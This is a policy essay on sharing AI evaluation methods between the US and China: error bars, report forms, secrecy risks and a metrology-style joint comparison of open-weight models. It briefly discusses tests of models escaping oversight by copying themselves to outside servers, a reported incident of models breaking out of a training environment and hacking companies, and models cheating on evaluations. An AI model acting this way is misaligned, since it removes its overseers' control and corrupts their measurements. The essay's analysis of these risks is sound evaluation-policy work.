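The prompts, tools and amount of computing used to get a score are usually more useful to a rival than the score's error bar. Suppose a report showed that a model scored 30% on a hacking test with a limit of 5 million tokens and 60% with a limit of 50 million. A rival with a similar model would learn that it was worth using ten times as many tokens. The prompts and tools could be even more useful, because the rival could copy them.

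Guest and Williams think the risk of sharing a test depends on which dangerous ability it measures. Evaluators often use prompts or extra training to strengthen an ability so that they can measure it, so sharing the details of a bioweapons test could help a rival build a model with knowledge of bioweapons. Guest and Williams consider it safer to share technical advice on testing whether a model could escape human oversight, for instance by copying itself to a server that its developer doesn't control, because a rival would have less reason to want that ability. But they admit that techniques for making a model more independent might also produce better AI agents in general.

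For secret tests, governments could limit the shared report to results from public agent software run with an agreed token budget. They could withhold any special prompts or show them only to an independent body, as STREAM allows. The shared score might then understate what the model can do, so it would be more useful for comparing models than for judging how dangerous one is. For tests on harmless subjects, it is better to publish everything, as CAISI did with its prompt for mathematics tests, so that another team can reproduce the results.

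Publishing a mixed model's estimates of item difficulty would also reveal information to a rival. If the items were steps in a cyberattack, the estimates would show which steps are easy for current models. An evaluator can publish the overall score and its interval without these estimates.

### Better measurement for developers

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on the same 200 items and keeps the one that scores higher. If one version is truly 3 points better, and the variance is the same as in the earlier example, the developer will keep the better version about 86% of the time. With 800 items, that rises to 98%. A developer who understood the statistics would know that the larger test was worth paying for, and over many such choices would end up with a better model.

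This is a real drawback of spreading good methods, and Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that a measure of a dangerous ability could guide someone trying to develop it. But they mean a particular test, and a developer can't use a formula for the standard error as a target. Chinese developers can already read the statistical literature, so a formal agreement would add little to what they know. The objection would be stronger for a new, unpublished method that made testing much cheaper, and a government could reasonably withhold it.

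Guest and Williams raise a related objection in a footnote. A country might prefer its rival to be bad at measuring its AI's offensive abilities, because a military that doesn't know what its AI can do will have more trouble planning an attack. But they expect sharing good evaluation methods to reduce accidents, since few developers would release a system they knew to be dangerous. They also suspect that governments lacking information tend to overestimate their rivals, which could speed up an arms race. Which effect matters more depends on whether a rival's AI is more likely to do harm through an attack or an accident. The choice of whether to share hardly arises for basic statistics, because neither government can now withhold them from the other.

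### Meetings and private calculations

People can reveal things in a meeting that they would not put on a form. Guest and Williams mention participants who disclose secrets deliberately to build trust, and others who do so accidentally while describing their research. Some Americans see this as a reason to hold talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials think AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that as a warning. Evaluators could instead do much of the work on statistics in writing. NIST already accepts comments on its drafts from anyone, so a Chinese institute could propose a change without attending a meeting.

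Some comparisons need data that neither side wants to hand over, such as the item-level results required for a paired comparison of two laboratories' models. Software may make these comparisons possible without sharing the data. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes an agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit whose program, PySyft, lets researchers analyse data without seeing or copying it. In principle, such a program could take both laboratories' results and return only the correlation between them.

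Both sides would have to trust the software, and shared infrastructure has the highest risk ratings in Bucknall and colleagues' table. Their suggestions for verification tools, open code and rewards for finding flaws, would also help here. The laboratories would also need to limit how many questions each could ask. A laboratory that asked for the correlation on 200 items, and then on 199 of them, could often work out whether the other's model had solved the missing item.

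### What each field would tell a rival

The table applies the nine-field form to the most revealing case, a secret hacking test of an unreleased model. For an open-weight model on a public benchmark, a rival could find out most of the entries on capabilities by running the test.

| Field | What a rival learns about capabilities | What a rival learns about priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | That the model exists, and which settings bring out its abilities | Which developers and models the government thinks worth testing |
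| Items and their source | Little without the score | Which kinds of attack worry the government; a full list of items would reveal much more |
| Number of items and runs | Almost nothing | Roughly how much the government spends on this danger, and how small a change or success rate it wants to detect |
| Elicitation | How to get more out of a similar model, and at what cost | What sort of attacker the government has in mind, such as one with a large computing budget |
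| Grader | Whether an AI model can judge such attacks reliably | What counts as a successful attack, if the form includes the grading rules |
| Estimate | How good the model is at hacking | A little from the choice of measure: counting any success in ten attempts suggests concern about attackers who can retry |
| Interval and its method | How sure the government is of the score | Nothing from the formula; the width can give away the number of items |
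| Exclusions | Which tasks the model or its software could not handle | Which subjects are too secret to report, if the form gives reasons |
| Known faults | Whether the model cheats, and whether its score is too high or too low | Little, though a developer could exploit an uncorrected fault to inflate a score |

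## The testing exchange proposed in the 2026 US-China dialogue

In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced AI models. Public accounts of the summit nine days later do not mention such an exchange.

### What the two governments agreed

China gave no details of the intergovernmental dialogue's scope when it announced the dialogue in May. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Bessent described it at the time as a way to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models.

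The two presidents reached further agreements in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence." The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the China-US AI Dialogue but otherwise closely matches the fact sheet. Both governments promised another exchange in November and a direct channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

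On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the United States expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was speaking before the meeting and only for the US side.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, says that Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, and that Trump listed super intelligence among several areas for cooperation. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that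 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side explained how that would work. The presidents can next discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The September announcements of the dialogue and the published extracts from Bessent's speech don't mention statistical or reporting methods, such as error bars, sample sizes or report forms. "Best practices for evaluating and testing" could cover all of these, but it could also mean techniques for breaking a model's safeguards, which are far more sensitive. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*), and agreeing on what a ± sign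 means would be similar work.

### One model, two scores

Suppose an American institute and a Chinese institute test the same model, each using 100 hacking tasks it wrote itself. The American institute reports a score of 62% and the Chinese institute 74%.

The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances:

SE = √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.74 × 0.26/100) = 0.065

The 12-point gap is therefore 1.8 standard errors. Two equally hard tests would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so chance could explain it. If each institute had used 400 items, the standard error would be 3.3 points and the gap would be 3.7 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 4,000 comparisons, so the institutes would have to look for another cause, such as harder items, a better prompt or a more lenient grader.

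If the reports left out the number of items, readers couldn't tell these two cases apart. An American official might then suspect the Chinese institute of exaggerating the danger, and a Chinese official might suspect the Americans of hiding it. The most direct benefit of a shared reporting standard is that each side can read the other's reports correctly.

However, neither government needs a dialogue to get most of this benefit. CAISI added standard errors to its reports without one. The benefit also depends on published reports, and CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its research by November. An agreed form would be much more useful if both sides also promised to publish a few completed forms each year.

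### Fewer false alarms

Small tests often produce large gaps by chance. If the model's true success rate is 68% on both institutes' items and each institute uses 100 items, the two scores will differ by at least ten points about 15% of the time. Two institutes that compared results on 12 unrelated tests a year would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one such gap. If each institute used 400 items per test, the chance of seeing at least one in a year would fall to about 3%.

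The harm from such false alarms is harder to estimate. The alarming events of 2026 were mostly incidents involving real systems. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several, including one in July in which OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and the model platform Hugging Face. Better error bars would not have prevented that incident or made it less worrying.

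Shared statistical and reporting methods could still make the new incident channel more useful. An alert that a model "sometimes" attacks outside computers is of little use to the other government. If the sending government reports that this happened in three of 50 test runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is 2% to 16%, and the other can judge how many runs it needs to check its own models for the same behaviour. Fifty runs would have a 95% chance of showing at least one case if the rate were 6%, but only a 64% chance if it were 2%.

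### Claims that the other side can check

Even with a detailed report, a rival can repeat a test only if it can get the model. This is generally easier for American evaluators than for Chinese ones. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, almost all Chinese models are open, while the strongest American ones are closed. When they wrote in July, the US government was restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic's chief executive had earlier refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

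An American laboratory can check a Chinese claim by running the model, while a Chinese laboratory often has only the American report. Full reports are therefore more valuable to Chinese readers than to American ones. A government concerned only with relative advantage might see that as a reason to refuse the exchange, although the United States would also gain if Chinese officials stopped misreading American results.

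### Working contacts

Exchanging methods would also introduce the people who run the tests to each other. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, argues that such talks can build confidence without trust. Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but a technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Questions about statistics suit this purpose well, because an evaluator who can't say how many items a test had, or what its error bar covers, probably hasn't run a careful test.

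Contacts of this kind can break down in a crisis. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that China suspended several dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call. Two statisticians who know each other could not overrule such decisions by their governments. Their contact would be most useful in quieter times, when one could ask the other about a puzzling number before it became a political argument.

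### How metrologists compare measurements

The United States and China already have a routine for checking each other's measurements, but it doesn't cover AI. In each country, a national metrology institute maintains the standards for quantities such as mass and temperature. The American institute is NIST, the parent body of CAISI, and the Chinese one is the National Institute of Metrology (NIM) in Beijing. NIM belongs to the State Administration for Market Regulation, which issued China's 2025 standard on generative AI services.

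Both institutes take part in the Mutual Recognition Arrangement, which metrology institutes from dozens of countries signed in 1999. Under the arrangement, institutes test their competence in what they call key comparisons. These usually go as follows:

1. The participants agree on a written protocol, which describes the object, the quantity to measure and the form of the report.
2. One institute, the pilot, sends the object around, or each participant sends an object of its own to the pilot.
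3. Each participant measures the object with its own equipment and sends the pilot a result, together with a full account of its uncertainty. A result without an uncertainty counts as incomplete.
4. Nobody sees the other results until all of them are in. If one looks odd, the pilot may ask that institute to check its arithmetic, but doesn't say whether the result seems too high or too low.
5. The pilot calculates a reference value, and the participants publish how far each result lies from it.

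The last step produces a pair of numbers, the degree of equivalence. If institute i reports the value xᵢ with standard uncertainty u(xᵢ), and the reference value x_ref is the weighted average of all the results, the two numbers are

dᵢ = xᵢ − x_ref

U(dᵢ) = 2 × √(u²(xᵢ) − u²(x_ref))

Here dᵢ is the institute's distance from the reference value, and U(dᵢ) is the uncertainty of that distance at roughly the 95% level. The formula for U(dᵢ) has a minus sign because the institute's own result is part of the average, so the two tend to move together. If dᵢ is larger than U(dᵢ), the institute has probably missed a source of error. When two institutes are compared directly, the distance is xᵢ − xⱼ and its uncertainty is 2 × √(u²(xᵢ) + u²(xⱼ)).

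NIST and NIM both took part in CCT-K7, a comparison that Stock, Solve and colleagues reported in 2006. It covered the triple point of water, the temperature at which ice, liquid water and vapour exist together, which defined the unit of temperature at the time. About twenty institutes each compared a sealed glass cell of very pure water with their national reference, then sent the cell to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris. The bureau measured all the cells against the same reference cells.

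The national references differed by about a ten-thousandth of a degree, which is a lot in this field. This was partly because natural water contains varying amounts of heavy hydrogen and oxygen, which slightly change the triple point, and only some institutes had corrected for this. In 2005 the international committee responsible for the unit specified which mixture the definition meant. The institutes had all been careful, but the definition had left out an important detail. Evaluators who leave a prompt or a token limit out of a report have the same problem on a much larger scale.

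### Could an open-weight model be the common object?

A downloaded model is in some ways a better test object than a glass cell, because every laboratory can have an identical copy that doesn't wear out or break in the post. The laboratories can confirm that their copies match by comparing hashes, short strings computed from the file that in practice change if anyone alters even one digit of it.

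Suppose three laboratories run the same open-weight model on the same 200 public items and collect ten answers to each. If the model behaves like Model A in the earlier examples, each laboratory's standard error for benchmark accuracy is 0.7 points. The reference value is the plain average of their three results, because the three uncertainties are equal.

| Laboratory | Score | Distance from the average of 79 | Uncertainty of that distance |
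|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | +1 | ±1.2 |
| Q | 80 | +1 | ±1.2 |
| R | 77 | −2 | ±1.2 |

Laboratory R's distance is larger than its uncertainty, so its setup probably differs from the others'. R could still be right, since P and Q might share a faulty answer key.

The laboratories have to use the error bar for benchmark accuracy. If they used the one for generalized accuracy, the uncertainty of the difference between two laboratories would be 5.3 points instead of 2.0, and the three-point gap between Q and R would look like noise.

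American and Chinese evaluators could run such a comparison in two rounds. In the first, both would use the same prompt, grader and settings, so a gap of more than two points would suggest a difference in hardware or in the software that runs the model, or a mistake. In the second, each would use its normal setup. If the laboratories measured scores of 80 and 79 in the first round but 84 and 78 in the second, the six-point gap would come mainly from elicitation. The Network's members have already done something like this with AI agents, but no Chinese institute took part.

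Contamination, which spoils most uses of public benchmarks, would matter much less here, because a model that has memorised some of the answers should get the same inflated score in both laboratories. The items only need to be hard enough that the model doesn't get nearly all of them right, since scores close to 100% leave little room for the laboratories' results to differ.

The analogy with metrology fails in several places. Hacking ability, unlike temperature, has no international definition, so two laboratories could agree perfectly on a benchmark score that is weak evidence of what a model could do to a real company's network. The institutes in CCT-K7 had a common definition that they could debate and correct.

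Incentives also differ, because a government gains little if its metrology institute measures water inaccurately, but it might want its own models to look safe or its rival's to look weak. A laboratory could follow every rule in a joint comparison, then put less effort into eliciting dangerous abilities when testing a domestic model in private. A good result in the comparison would therefore show that the laboratory can measure accurately, but not that it does so in every test.

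Another difficulty is that key comparisons often take years from protocol to final report, while AI developers replace their leading models within months. The laboratories could partly avoid this problem by all testing the same old model, since the comparison is meant to check the laboratories. But testing an old model can't show whether they know how to test an agent that works for several days.

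Finally, the relevant expertise is in one institution in the United States but spread across several in China. NIST is the American metrology institute and also houses CAISI. In China, NIM has experience with NIST comparisons, while CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory have experience testing language models. A Chinese team would probably need people from both kinds of institution.

### The case for a modest exchange

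In a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander say they want the dialogue to be a regular exchange of information between technical experts, with no bargaining. Testing protocols would be central, along with other ways of assessing risks before release. They would exclude export controls, access to American models and any pressure on China to restrict open models. Sheehan calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the talks help both do it better.

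Sheehan accepts that a test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. He suggests judging each technique by how much it adds to a model's safety compared with its capability, and thinks even an adversary should have a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. If technical exchanges prove too risky, he would move to broader conversations about approaches to testing. Statistical methods would fit either plan because they do very little to increase a model's abilities.

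A common reporting standard conflicts somewhat with this parallel approach. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the two governments shouldn't aim even for shared norms, and an agreed form is a shared norm, though a very small one. Each government could avoid this problem by publishing its own form and explaining how its fields correspond to the other's. A Chinese report that gives 930 acceptable answers out of 1,000 and an American report that gives 93.0 ± 0.8 contain the same information, and a reader with a conversion table could use both.

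Other, more sceptical specialists have reached similar conclusions. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at a Brookings event in October that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lacked the necessary data. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. At the same event, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

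### Expertise without authority

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* gives a practical reason such plans may fail: the gap between expertise and authority in both capitals. Bessent leads for the United States, but the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and his staff is small. CAISI has the expertise, but the White House pushed out its new head in April 2026, four days after he started. In China, many ministries have a stake in AI, but there is no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

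The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, led to little, although later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two accounts explain the failure differently, but neither describes a meeting between model evaluators from the two countries. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted towards politics and trade. Asia Society describes the channel as staffed by generalists from diplomacy and the National Security Council, without the institutions that could evaluate models.

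The gap matters less for statistics than for most subjects on the agenda. An agreement to delay the release of a dangerous model requires someone with the power to delay it, but CAISI and CAICT can agree on how to report uncertainty intervals without power over any company. They do need permission to talk and to publish, and CAISI's freedom to publish is in doubt. A short written mandate from both governments, naming two institutes and one comparison, would probably be enough.

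### Reciprocity

Some Chinese scholars want an exchange on testing, but on equal terms. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a dialogue on terminology, as examples of narrow subjects where the two countries' interests overlap. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University lists model-evaluation methods among the things to exchange, but warns that China won't accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. According to the newsletter that collected these views, they don't represent official policy.

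American officials could easily break Cai's condition by accident. Most of the recent guidance on AI error bars comes from Western companies and institutes, such as Anthropic, NIST and the British institute. If American officials asked Chinese evaluators to adopt NIST's guidance, they would be offering the one-sided arrangement that Cai rejects, even if the formulas were sound. The two sides could instead start with problems they share, such as scores reported without intervals. China also has practices to offer, including its minimum sample sizes and Shanghai AI Laboratory's grid of results for individual challenges.

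A joint comparison could also be reciprocal. The laboratories could test one open-weight model from each country, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and each side could choose one of the two public benchmarks used. An institute in a third country, such as Singapore, could collect the results and release them all at the same time.

### Standards capture

Standards capture happens when one party gets rules adopted that look neutral but favour its own companies or policies. Each government has grounds to suspect the other. CAISI's official mission includes helping to secure American dominance of international standards. Kimmel reports that American critics worry that Beijing uses words such as "secure" and "controllable" to mean protecting its own technology and national security. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that dialogue must not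 "drift toward global governance".

Neither country could gain much by influencing the choice of statistical formulas. A 95% interval for 80 successes in 100 attempts is equally wide whichever country made the model, and "standard error" means the same to statisticians in Beijing and Washington. Rules about which results count and how many test items are required could more easily be written to favour one side. A standard that accepted only results outsiders could reproduce from downloaded weights would favour China's developers, which mostly release their models openly. One that accepted only tests using the developer's own best tools would favour large American companies that already work closely with CAISI. A high minimum number of items would be cheap to meet in tests that use written questions but very expensive in tests of AI agents, so it would favour whichever country relied on simpler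 tests.

The safest standard would therefore require evaluators to disclose their methods and would prescribe as little else as possible. Evaluators could choose any reasonable prompt, formula or number of items, but would have to state their choices. This would be less satisfying than a single method, and readers would still need to convert between reports, but either government would gain very little by manipulating the standard.

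### Empty talks and intelligence gathering

The history of US-China talks gives ample reason for scepticism. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the earlier official talks modest. Kimmel writes that some people in Washington think China benefits from long negotiations because they delay any change, and adds that both governments may want a meeting mainly to have something to announce. In 2015, the two countries agreed not to support the theft of commercial secrets through hacking, but the agreement covered only theft intended to give companies an advantage, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

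Kimmel also asked 13 experts to rate 12 topics for a dialogue. The seven former US officials gave only two topics a better-than-even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The six people who work in unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The survey suggests that people who have negotiated with China expect less from a dialogue, but with so few respondents, all from Kimmel's own contacts or referrals, it can't show how common either view is.

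A joint comparison would at least make it easy to recognise a process without substance. Observers could check whether the two laboratories had published scores for the same model by an agreed date, without having to judge either side's intent. A general promise to share best practices would be harder to check, because officials could fulfil it by giving a slide presentation.

Intelligence gathering is a more awkward objection because some supporters of talks present it as a benefit. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said at an event in July that dialogue helps Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and even "how to exploit" them. A wary Chinese official could still safely let evaluators discuss public formulas and open-weight models, but few other subjects.

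### Too minor to matter?

The opposite objection is that sharing formulas may achieve little if they are safe to share only because they reveal nothing important. On this view, officials could spend a year agreeing on error bars while the dangers grew, and then present the agreement as progress. Jeffrey Prescott, in the same Carnegie series as Sheehan, has already accused Washington, Beijing and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action".

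Much of this is right. A shared formula wouldn't stop either country from releasing a dangerous model, and it wouldn't reveal a model that the other side had decided to hide. Anyone can adopt the methods without a summit, because they are free to download. If statistics took up the limited time that Bessent and his counterparts have for AI, the loss could well outweigh the benefit, so technical staff should handle the work.

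But more ambitious agreements would depend on measurements that both sides accept. Suppose the two governments agreed that no company should release a model that succeeds at 20% or more of a set of dangerous tasks. A model with a true success rate of 15% would reach that limit by chance in about one test in ten if each test had 100 tasks, and in fewer than one in a hundred if each had 400. A different prompt could change the score by more than chance would. Without common rules for sample size, setup and repeat tests, the first borderline result would start a dispute about whether anyone had broken the agreement, and each side could support its position with an honest test.

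Governments can't settle those rules quickly once such a dispute has begun. Twenty metrology institutes with no reason to deceive each other discovered only through a comparison that they had been using slightly different water. American and Chinese evaluators have never publicly measured the same model under an agreed protocol, so neither government knows whether their scores would differ by one point or by ten. To find out, they would need an open-weight model, a few hundred public test items and permission to publish the results.
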